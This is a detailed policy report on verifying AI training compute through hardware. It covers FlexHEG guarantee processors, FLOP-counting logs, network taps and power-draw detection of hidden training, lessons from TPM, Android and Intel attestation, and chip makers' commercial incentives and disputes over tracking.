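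An open design also doesn't prove that the factory built the chip as designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary during design and manufacture. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem.

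*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) states that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips. It suggests extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, and encouraging companies to open up their existing security processors.

Shared standards therefore help mainly with verifying a chip's identity and firmware, and they still require the maker's cooperation throughout. They don't make operation counts comparable or make different chips round numbers the same way.

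### A separate processor beside the accelerator

Petrie and colleagues propose moving the checks to a separate processor that outsiders can audit. They call the approach Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, and wrote their reports on it for ARIA, a British government research agency.

The accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" between it and the outside world. The processor could monitor the data and instructions going in and out and sign a statement about the work, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule. For verification alone, the enclosure only needs to show whether anyone has opened it. To enforce rules on future use, it would have to disable the accelerator when someone tampers with the enclosure.

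The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish the design without giving away an accelerator maker's secrets. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest checking that factories build the processor correctly by comparing the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two agree on.

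They compare four places to put the checking functions:

| Where the functions go | Help needed from the chip's maker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the accelerator or on its circuit board | Extensive | 3.7 to 7.9 years before the new chips replace older ones in frontier training |
| In a part added later, such as a network card | Less, but installing it still takes cooperation | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
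| In new firmware for processors already on the accelerator | Extensive, because the firmware needs a manufacturer's signature | Hard for outsiders to audit |
| In software on the server's main processor, backed by attestation | The hardware must already support attestation | Cannot stop a developer from running other software |

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data centres can already use network cards and accelerators from different manufacturers, as Amazon does in its Nvidia NVL72 racks. Modern cards can handle 100 gigabytes a second and encrypt the data as it passes. The guarantee processor could treat the accelerator as a black box, so adapting it to new chip designs would be quicker.

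A guarantee processor on the network card could monitor all the traffic between servers, but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs within a server. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory and 900 with other GPUs over NVLink, but only 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. The processor could also read the accelerator's memory directly, although Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that such readings may be unreliable against a sophisticated opponent.

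Placing the processor closer to the chip would let it monitor more of the chip's traffic but require faster hardware. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's own. Encrypting the NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent, and encrypting the traffic towards the network about 0.5 per cent.

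### Counting FLOP across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne work through one guarantee in detail, a count of all the operations that could have contributed to a model. They call a guarantee processor on the data path an "interlock". Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work has reached it:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears its stored data.
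2. The interlock creates a new identity for the session and sets its own accelerator's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. If both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

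Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log of a million accelerators would be roughly 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes of data that accelerators usually exchange.

The count also has to cover data from outside the cluster, because that data may contain the results of earlier computing. The interlock would record a hash of the incoming data, and an auditor could later confirm that they had inspected data with that hash. Alternatively, the system could accept only data above a minimum age. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with, for example, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through a series of runs would take at least 30 months.

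The log works the same way for every accelerator, but Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock already has a count of the operations its own accelerator has done. They suggest getting this count from the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power use, all of which vary between designs. The interlock would therefore add up the counts reliably, but one maker's count would still not be comparable with another's. Metering blocks inside each chip could supply the count, but the chip's designer would have to build them in.

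The log's total could also differ from the legal total, because the log may miss work whose results an accelerator never sends on. This includes failed attempts at generating reasoning text, and the European Commission's rules suggest those should count.

For more complex guarantees, the developer would declare every operation, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random part of each result to check it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor for Nvidia's Blackwell chip should have about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, enough to check one of its 192 processing units. The guarantee processor would also need to reproduce the accelerator's rounding to match its results exactly.

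### What FlexHEG would take to build

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to between about 40 and 90 person-years of work, before anyone combines the parts into one system:

| Part | Estimated work (person-years) |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing chips | 12 to 44 |
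| Checked record of each operation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of that record | 4 for basic guarantees, 10 or more for complex ones |

Petrie and Aarne think the system could be deployed within two to four years if it fits easily into existing servers. Otherwise, it would have to wait until accelerator designers included it in new products. In April 2025, they aimed to have it ready for large-scale use by 2027. As a rough guide, they suggest an acceptable extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary use and 5 per cent if regulations require it.

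One existing prototype measures power use at high resolution from outside the accelerator. It therefore tests a much smaller part of the idea than an interlock that controls data flow would.

The enclosure may depend more on the accelerator's design than the guarantee processor does. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each Nvidia B200 while keeping tools away from the chip. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to adapt to different chips, but opening it to replace a broken chip would weaken the security. The operator could include spare chips instead. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work better in Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips connect in a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

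Petrie and Aarne also think that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. Petrie and colleagues add that FlexHEG could govern only the most compute-intensive AI work, because some actors will always have computing power outside the system. The processor also can't detect what someone will do with a result, such as whether a person searching for software flaws intends to repair or exploit them.

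Using a network card would reduce the accelerator maker's role, but other companies would still have to cooperate. Large cloud companies have their own networking hardware and protocols, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly to replace. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, so a verifier would need the same company's help whether it used the network card or the accelerator.

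### The six layers of verification

Off-chip verification uses equipment that is separate from the accelerator and its security features. Baker and colleagues include two forms of it among six "layers", each of which could, if fully developed, verify compliance on its own:

- **Security features in the chip**, such as attestation and signed firmware.
- **Network taps**, devices that record data moving between chips or servers.
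- **Analogue sensors**, which measure physical quantities such as power draw. The verifier would also rerun parts of the declared work on trusted machines.
- **Whistleblower programmes**, which let employees report violations safely.
- **Interviews** with employees.
- **National intelligence**, including intercepted communications.

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence don't depend on the chip's design, and governments could start using them soon. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

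Cameras and inspectors support several of these layers. Inspectors could check random samples of chips from the factory to disposal, while cameras record the chips' movements. Inspectors could also look for tampering with the sealed cases of sensors and network taps. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include tamper-proof cameras, and four include off-chip measurements.

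Sensors and taps can be simpler than accelerators, and their designers can put security before speed. A government could add some of them to existing data centres. They are less precise, however, because the verifier has to infer the chip's activity from outside. Baker and colleagues recommend these methods mainly where it wouldn't matter if a small share of the computing went undeclared. Precise results might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, and therefore millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

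### Watching the network

A network tap works best close to the chips, where the chipmaker's help matters most. To record all the data passing between accelerators, someone would have to redesign or modify hardware that is often secret or built into the same package as the chip. A tap farther away is easier to install but misses much of the traffic.

Another difficulty, Baker and colleagues note, is that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key. The NVLink encryption in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, would hide the data from a tap.

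Cankaya and colleagues avoid most of the dependence on chip design by placing their device at the edge of the data centre. They have published a design but have not built the device. It would compute a hash of everything entering or leaving the data centre and send only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter on the outgoing optical fibre would give the data centre's owner a copy of the signal, so the owner could check that the device was sending nothing else. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

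The owner would keep the original data. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work. If the owner had misreported a share *p* of the records, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* checks would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would give the verifier a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

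Cankaya and colleagues want the system to work for data centres with 100,000 or more accelerators. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

The design mainly aims to stop an owner from secretly taking the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, which is a narrower purpose than checking a training run. It doesn't directly prevent that work, and the calculations assume that most of the traffic comes from customers using a finished language model. The design also requires physical monitoring to ensure that no data leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues leave rerunning the work to others, and that step, like all recomputation, still depends on the chip.

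### Recognising training from its power use

Training has a recognisable pattern of power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier trained on these recordings could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models not in its training data. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights.

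Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. The program usually still detected it, but its success rate for the hardest disguise was only 48 to 88 per cent until they added another test. They have not shown whether the method works on other accelerators.

Some evidence suggests that such patterns carry over between Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used power, temperature and activity readings from nine Nvidia GPU models. They trained a program on eight models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. It identified undisguised training with 100 per cent accuracy on eight of the nine and more than 99 per cent on the B200. A program trained on only one GPU model did worse, especially when trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-centre chip.

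These readings came from the chips' own counters, so a verifier would need protected hardware and firmware to trust them. An external probe would avoid that problem, but it measures only current. These results don't establish that a program trained on data from Nvidia chips would recognise training on a TPU or an Ascend.

Another method doesn't require transferring what a program has learned from one chip to another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's current while the chip did the work its operator had declared. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It needed no examples of training because it compared the chip's current only with earlier recordings from the same chip.

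In the main test, the program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

The method could in principle work on any accelerator, but the verifier would have to make new recordings for each one. Kimpson found that the recordings must cover every kind of declared work and that the verifier must control the recording process. They should also span several days. In one check, about four minutes of recordings from a single day led the program to flag 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so an inspector would still have to find out whether it was training.

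The test used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test a single probe on several GPUs or measure how the effort would grow for a company running many models. Both questions would arise in a large training cluster.

### Estimating the amount of computing from power

It is harder to work out how much computing a chip has done. In principle, a verifier could subtract the energy used for cooling and other overheads from the total, then divide the rest by the energy needed for each operation:

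operations = (total energy − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The energy per operation depends on the chip, the number format and the values being multiplied. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range of 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules on an Nvidia A100. One joule could therefore power between about 50 billion and 1.3 trillion operations, a 25-fold difference.

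Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared computing a power reading could fail to rule out. Even when the verifier had confirmed the declared work and its number format, the worst-case figure was 1.16 times the chip's maximum output in that format. This is a cautious upper limit, but an example they constructed still reached 0.41 times that output.

The figure fell to 0.059, or about 6 per cent of the chip's capacity, under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. That is a large improvement, but rerunning the work would normally require another chip of the same design. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could also convert the developer's code to run on different hardware, or imitate the chip in software. One expert they interviewed estimated that imitation would cost about 10,000 times as much as using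 the real chip, so it would be practical only for very small checks.

Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the A100's own energy counter and left tests with external meters and larger systems to future work. Someone would also have to repeat the measurements for every other accelerator, in each number format it supports. They could do this without the maker's help if they had access to the chip, but accurate documentation would make it easier.

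### When the checks are not good enough

Koopmanschap and Barten hope that off-chip methods could cover accelerators without built-in security, but they call it an open question whether such methods "cover every case". They therefore rely on a last resort that works for any design, in which the operator turns off the chips if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes the same fallback. It lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the ways to check how chips are used. If the treaty's technical body decides the available methods are inadequate, the owner must power down the chips, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off.

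An inspector does not need the maker's keys, firmware or documentation to confirm that a chip is off. However, while the chip is off, its owner cannot use it for permitted work either. A country whose accelerators were harder to verify would have to turn off more of them, so the choice of chip would still affect what each country could do under the treaty.

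## What does the history of trusted computing show about systems with many makers?

Many manufacturers can take part in one attestation system, but earlier systems relied on a central authority that could withdraw trust, or on owners who had little reason to cheat. Many companies make the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in ordinary computers, to a single specification. Android's key attestation also covers phones from many makers, and Google is in charge of it. Intel alone makes the processors with its SGX and TDX protections, and it has repeatedly had to restore trust in them.

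### The TPM: one specification, many products

The first TPM specification appeared in 2001, and most modern computers have a TPM, according to *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024). Some TPMs are separate chips, while others are part of the main processor or its firmware.

A TPM holds secret keys. As the computer starts, the TPM also stores hashes of the software and settings in 24 registers, and it can sign these values for an outsider. But many of its everyday uses don't involve an outsider. The engineering firm sigma star (2026) describes uses such as disk encryption and protecting the computer's start-up. With disk encryption, the TPM unlocks a key for the same machine, so nobody else has to evaluate the signed values.

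When outsiders do rely on these reports, they often do so under a contract. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes how Google's cloud signs certificates for its own virtual TPMs and Microsoft's cloud runs its own attestation service. These arrangements work for paying customers, but each is specific to one provider.

The shared specification also allowed TPMs to differ a lot. Over seven years, Svenda and colleagues collected data from 78 TPM firmware versions by six manufacturers. The manufacturers don't publish their source code, so the researchers studied the TPMs from the outside, for example by examining the keys the TPMs produced. The cryptographic code changed surprisingly often, and the reasons weren't in the public security certificates. Nine of the 78 versions were marked as following revisions of the specification that the researchers couldn't find in public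 sources.

Each TPM has a built-in endorsement key that identifies it, and the survey also found that manufacturers often generated this key outside the chip. A verifier then has to trust that nobody at the factory kept a copy. Two accelerators could meet the same attestation standard and still differ in where their keys were generated.

*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a software library in Infineon's security chips had been generating weak keys since at least 2012, including in certified products. Other companies had built the chips into their own devices, so Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all had to issue updates or advice. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-15361* (2017) lists Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption, the YubiKey 4 security token and a data-protection feature in Chrome OS among the affected technologies.

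Nemec and colleagues had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys when they announced the flaw and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. They had told Infineon about the flaw eight months earlier so that the companies would have time to prepare.

The repair depended on several parties. The US Department of Defense's *RSA Key Generation Vulnerability Affecting Trusted Platform Modules* told users to install firmware from their computer's maker, then clear the TPM so that it would generate new keys. An owner who wanted a weak key could have skipped both steps. Some accelerators would be harder to repair because their makers fuse a key into the chip, as Nvidia does, and clearing the chip can't replace that key.

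### Android: many phone makers, one authority

Google has required manufacturers to install a Google-supplied attestation key on every device with Android 8.0 or higher, as Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*. An online service, such as a bank's, can request and check a phone's report much as a customer does with an Nvidia chip, except that the certificates lead back to Google rather than to the phone's maker.

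Google publishes a list of revoked and suspended keys and gives a reason for each, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Anyone checking a phone's report can download the list, whichever company made the phone.

App developers have been slow to use the system. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that just under 1 per cent of the keys in the Android apps it examined requested attestation. That was still an increase from January 2021, when an earlier study scanned about 113,000 apps and found only five that used attestation.

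Some phone makers failed to protect their attestation keys, which let people pass off other devices as genuine. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains why the damage is hard to contain. Many phones share each key so that apps can't use it to track an individual phone. If Google revokes a leaked key, every genuine phone with that key also fails attestation, but if it doesn't, false reports continue to pass.

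A bank that accepts phones from every manufacturer therefore depends on the least careful one. Google forbids the practices that expose keys, but A-SIT Plus notes that Google can't fully automate the checks, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. Careless handling also affects app-signing keys. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked exposed keys to 252 preinstalled apps from seven manufacturers.

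Google's answer was to stop putting secret attestation keys into phones at the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the replacement:

1. The phone generates its own pair of keys and never releases the secret one.
2. The manufacturer sends the public key to Google.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone asks Google to certify new attestation keys.
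4. Google checks the request and issues certificates that generally last no more than two months.

Google can now cut off a phone with compromised software by refusing to renew its certificates, and can restore trust once the owner updates the phone. The change took years. Bires expected Google to require the new system in Android 13, but A-SIT Plus says the requirement came with Android 15. Older phones still use factory-installed keys.

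Verifiers also had to update the certificates they trusted. Google introduced a new root certificate, the one at the top of the chain, in 2026. Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, warned that verifiers that hadn't added it by 10 April would reject reports from most modern Android phones.

Google could impose these changes because manufacturers want their phones certified for its version of Android. Nobody has comparable power over all accelerator makers, so an international verifier would have to decide for itself whether to stop accepting a careless maker's reports.

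### Intel: restoring trust after a flaw

SGX protects part of a program from the rest of the computer, and the newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Intel makes both, so it is clear who must fix a flaw or publish new reference values. Ansari still calls SGX's history "cautionary" because researchers found one weakness after another.

Intel calls its repair process a "TCB recovery". The TCB, or trusted computing base, is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists its 21st recovery in February 2026, nine months after the 19th recovery.

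When Intel discloses a flaw, it releases corrected code and new reference data. Computer makers often have to include the code in an update to the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. The machine's owner then installs the update, and the next attestation report shows the new version. A customer can check the report against the new data to see whether the owner has installed the update.

But customers have to request the new data to get it on the day of disclosure, because the default data changes only 12 months later. For the February 2026 recovery, the default changes on 10 February 2027. A verifier using the default in December 2026 would still count machines without February's fixes as up to date.

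Intel notes that the delay gives cloud companies time to update all their machines, but a dishonest owner could also exploit it. Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, pointed out that a cloud company could put off security updates for a year without its customers being able to tell. Intel responded by numbering its sets of reference data so that verifiers could distinguish them.

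A regulator could require the newest data from the first day, but honest data centres would then fail verification until they had installed the update. It could instead set its own deadline and, until then, treat reports from machines without the fix as weaker evidence. If there were several accelerator makers, it would need to agree such a timetable with each.

### What the makers exclude

People with physical access to the hardware have defeated attestation. AMD and Intel both say their protections are not designed to withstand such attacks. In October 2025, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* stated that the company did not plan a fix for one of them, and Intel's *TEE.fail* confirmed that its own position had not changed. The makers do sometimes fix weaknesses they have not promised to protect against. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary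 Code Execution* describes fixes, released in December 2025, for a different weakness that also required physical access.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain this exclusion. The makers assume that the processor sits in a trustworthy data centre, and the cloud company has a contract and a reputation to protect. But an ordinary attestation report contains no evidence of where the processor is.

Intel has proposed a way to add some of that evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier matches the statement to an identity number in the machine's attestation report.

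The machine's owner, the cloud company or whoever manages the machines signs these statements, not Intel. This helps a customer who trusts a well-known cloud company and wants to know that it runs the machine, but it would help much less if the cloud company were the suspect. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could move a machine out of its data centre and keep using the statement until it expired or someone updated the records. Intel's software makes the statements valid for five years by default.

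### The reference-value problem

Each valid combination of hardware and firmware adds an entry to the verifier's list of reference values, and somebody has to remove or downgrade that entry when researchers find a flaw.

The list of reference values can grow quickly. A TPM register can combine the hashes of several pieces of software into one value, which changes if any piece changes. A computer with four components, each with five approved versions, has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 valid combinations. The verifier can avoid storing all 625 values by asking for a log of the separate hashes. It then needs only 4 × 5 = 20 reference values, and can check that the hashes in the log combine to give the value in the register. But it still has to check whether any two approved versions are unsafe together.

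Intel's table shows how much upkeep one maker's products can require. It lists 19 groups of supported processors and 24 sets of flaws from recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026. Each of the 456 cells shows whether a processor group is affected and, if so, what kind of update it needs. A machine can also be in an intermediate state, with current updates but settings that are less secure than they should be.

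Even the software that checks reports can have errors. Starting with the 18th recovery in late 2024, Intel's verification library sometimes gave an incomplete list of the security notices that applied to a machine, though it still reported correctly whether the machine was up to date. Intel released a fix in late 2025.

When a system has several makers, the verifier also depends on several sources of information. Under CoRIM, the IETF's draft format for reference values, manufacturers, distributors and device owners can all supply the values. If the device owner is under suspicion, the verifier needs them from someone else. Although the format is shared, Intel's profile adds features that verification software must specifically support. The IETF's *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (2026) defines another set of features for Arm's system.

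The makers' lists of flaws may be incomplete too. Svenda and colleagues found that notices about TPM flaws didn't always make clear which versions were affected, and that some makers fixed the same problem inconsistently. A verifier that relied only on those notices could have accepted firmware it should have rejected.

For accelerators, the number of entries should be manageable. If 30 chip models each had six firmware versions in use, the verifier would need 180 entries, plus others for drivers, main processors and network equipment. It would probably be harder to get accurate values from every maker, and quick warnings when those values change, than to store them. A maker that also trains its own models might have a reason to delay a warning about its chips.

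### Are accelerators like phones and computers?

Accelerators are in some ways easier to manage than phones. There are far fewer of them, they cost far more, and the large numbers needed for a big training run sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. An authority could register each chip and send someone to check that its owner had installed an update, which Google can't do for every phone.

An authority could also revoke one accelerator at a time. Each Nvidia data-centre chip already has its own key, so revoking one wouldn't affect the others. Android phones share keys for privacy, but a regulator wants to identify individual chips. If the same identity appeared in two places at once, the authority would have a reason to investigate.

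AMD and Intel assume that the data centre is trustworthy, and inspection could partly replace that assumption. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods do, because preventing it completely is not realistic. Inspectors could seal servers and return to check the seals.

The main difference that makes AI training harder to verify is that the chips' owner may be the attacker. A-SIT Plus expects leaked Android keys to have little effect on security in most uses, partly because criminals who want to defraud many people have cheaper methods. The leaks matter most when the attacker controls the device. A company or state hiding a training run would control thousands of devices for months and could employ its own hardware engineers.

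Such an owner also wouldn't have to defeat attestation on every chip. In Shavit's example, fewer than 4 per cent of the chips were enough. The owner could choose those chips and work on them between inspections.

Contracts provide less protection here as well. A cloud customer that catches its provider cheating can sue or switch providers. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach argue that provider-specific attestation breaks down when the parties are independent and don't trust each other. They also consider having one company control the hardware from manufacture to use. Apple does this in the data centres for its AI services, but outsiders can't independently verify the result.

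The record therefore supports attestation within one country, where a regulator can inspect data centres and punish false reports, more strongly than attestation between rival states. According to Ansari, the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access is substantial but narrowing.

### Variety can limit the damage

One clear advantage of mixing designs is that a flaw in one may leave the others sound. The Infineon flaw did not affect TPMs that generated their keys with other makers' code. A later flaw affected certain TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics. In each case, an organisation with several makers' products could have kept trusting some of its machines.

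The advantage disappears when makers use the same code. In June 2025, the Trusted Computing Group reported a flaw in its reference implementation, sample code that TPM makers can build on. AMD believed its firmware TPM was affected, according to a notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing. TechRadar's *This new TPM 2.0 security flaw could spell big trouble* covered earlier flaws that potentially affected "billions" of devices. If several accelerator makers adopted the same open root of trust, more people could examine it, but any flaw they missed would be in all those makers' chips.

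Variety also helps a verifier less than it helps an ordinary user, who wants some of the machines to keep working safely. An owner who wants to cheat needs only one flawed design, and can buy more of those chips if they are available. If each of five independent designs has a 10 per cent chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year, the chance that all five do so that year is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent.

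The verifier can reject reports from chips with the flawed design and inspect those chips in person, while still accepting reports from other designs. How much this helps depends on the maker's share of computing power. A flaw in all of Nvidia's chips would leave about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power without reliable reports, compared with about 5 per cent for a flaw in all of AMD's.

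## What do chip makers gain or lose by building verification in?

A chip maker gains from verification features if customers will pay for them, or if a government allows more sales because of them. It loses if buyers start to see its chips as a foreign government's surveillance equipment. Nvidia has faced both pressures since 2025. It built a tool that can show where a chip is but can't prove what the chip has been training. Nvidia kept this tool optional for almost a year, then made it compulsory for some foreign customers the day before its chief executive appeared before Congress.

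### Companies that sell to anyone

A company that sells its chips to others, such as Nvidia or AMD, can market security as a feature. Nvidia developed its signed reports for the confidential computing market, and a verifier would also need them.

Governments can also reward chip makers for building verification in. The United States restricts where companies may send advanced chips, and it might grant export licences faster to a maker that could show where its chips were. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology made this case to congressional leaders in June 2026, predicting higher sales, quicker approvals and access to new markets (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). The prediction is plausible, but the companies are not neutral, since a tracking rule would probably bring them business. One of them, GeoComply, already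 checks customers' locations for streaming and betting services.

The main risk is losing foreign buyers. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Buyers elsewhere may also dislike a chip that reports to an American company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that tracking could push foreign governments towards Huawei, although Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

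Verification can also force a maker to reveal its firmware code and details of its counters and arithmetic, which could help a rival design a competing chip. A location check reveals much less than a check on training, so a merchant maker has less reason to resist it.

A chip maker that is alone in building verification in also attracts suspicion that its rivals avoid. An industry-wide rule would spread that suspicion among American companies, but neither a rule nor incentives would bind Huawei. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt verification.

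### Companies that use their own chips

A company that runs its own chips has good reasons to know where they are. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the account is right, tracking is practical on at least one design besides Nvidia's, though outsiders cannot treat Google's private records as evidence.

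Few of these companies' customers have a reason to ask for such evidence. Anthropic, the largest outside user of Amazon's Trainium, is big enough to ask Amazon for stronger security. But it would want that security to keep its models secret from Amazon, and it has no obvious commercial reason to want a record of how much training it did. Demand for that record would have to come from a regulator, who could use it against the company that produced it. When Google trains on its own TPUs, the evidence about its training would also come from Google itself.

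Microsoft buys large numbers of Nvidia chips and also designs its own chip, Maia. It can press Nvidia for evidence about the chips it buys, but has little commercial reason to produce the same evidence about Maia for anyone else. However, Microsoft and Google helped launch Caliptra, so in-house designers do invest in security that protects their own data centres.

In-house makers could adopt verification quickly if a government required it. Google and Amazon design their own chips and control most of the data centers that hold them, so they have few buyers to persuade and could update the firmware themselves. Google's advantage shrinks as it sells complete TPU systems to other companies, because it then has to consider foreign buyers' fears, as Nvidia does.

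AMD's position is closer to Nvidia's. It sells to many buyers and could lose some, but it could also win customers by matching Nvidia's security features. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip makers' lobby group, represents both companies and opposes mandatory tracking. Individual members may not share that view, as later events at Nvidia showed.

### Chinese makers

Huawei and Cambricon sell mainly within China, so faster American export licences would be worth little to them. The Chinese government has more influence over what they build. It might want domestic chips to report to its own regulators, for much the same reasons the US government wants reports from Nvidia's chips. But a Chinese maker could hardly offer to have its chips report to foreign inspectors without its government's consent.

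Chinese chip makers can also profit from doubts about American hardware. A Chinese company that stops buying Nvidia chips needs another supplier, and Huawei is the most obvious domestic one.

### Beijing's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, its weakened chip for the Chinese market. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited American AI experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the security risks and submit supporting material, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

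Nvidia denied the accusation almost at once. *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) reported the company's assurance that its products have no backdoors, or hidden ways in, for remote access or control. On 5 August the company published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia rejected both backdoors and kill switches, whether secret or required by law, and compared a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Beijing had no easy way to check the denial, because most of Nvidia's firmware is secret.

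In its reply, Nvidia accepted optional software features that the user controls, such as those that help people find a lost phone, but argued that controls wired into a chip are different. The distinction is reasonable, and Nvidia relied on it when it later released a tracking tool.

Signs of lost sales appeared within two weeks. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. This is the best evidence that suspicion can drive customers away from a merchant chip maker, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tracking, because China was also trying to depend less on foreign chips. The suspicion also arose when tracking was only a proposal, so Nvidia could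 not have avoided it just by leaving the feature out.

### An optional tool and a lobbying campaign

Until 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it couldn't track its products after selling them. Independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology needed to do so was already in the chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, which it now calls Fleet Intelligence. The software reports chips' power use, temperature and errors, and Nvidia presented it as a way to keep them working. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it could not change a chip's settings. In the announcement, Nvidia repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

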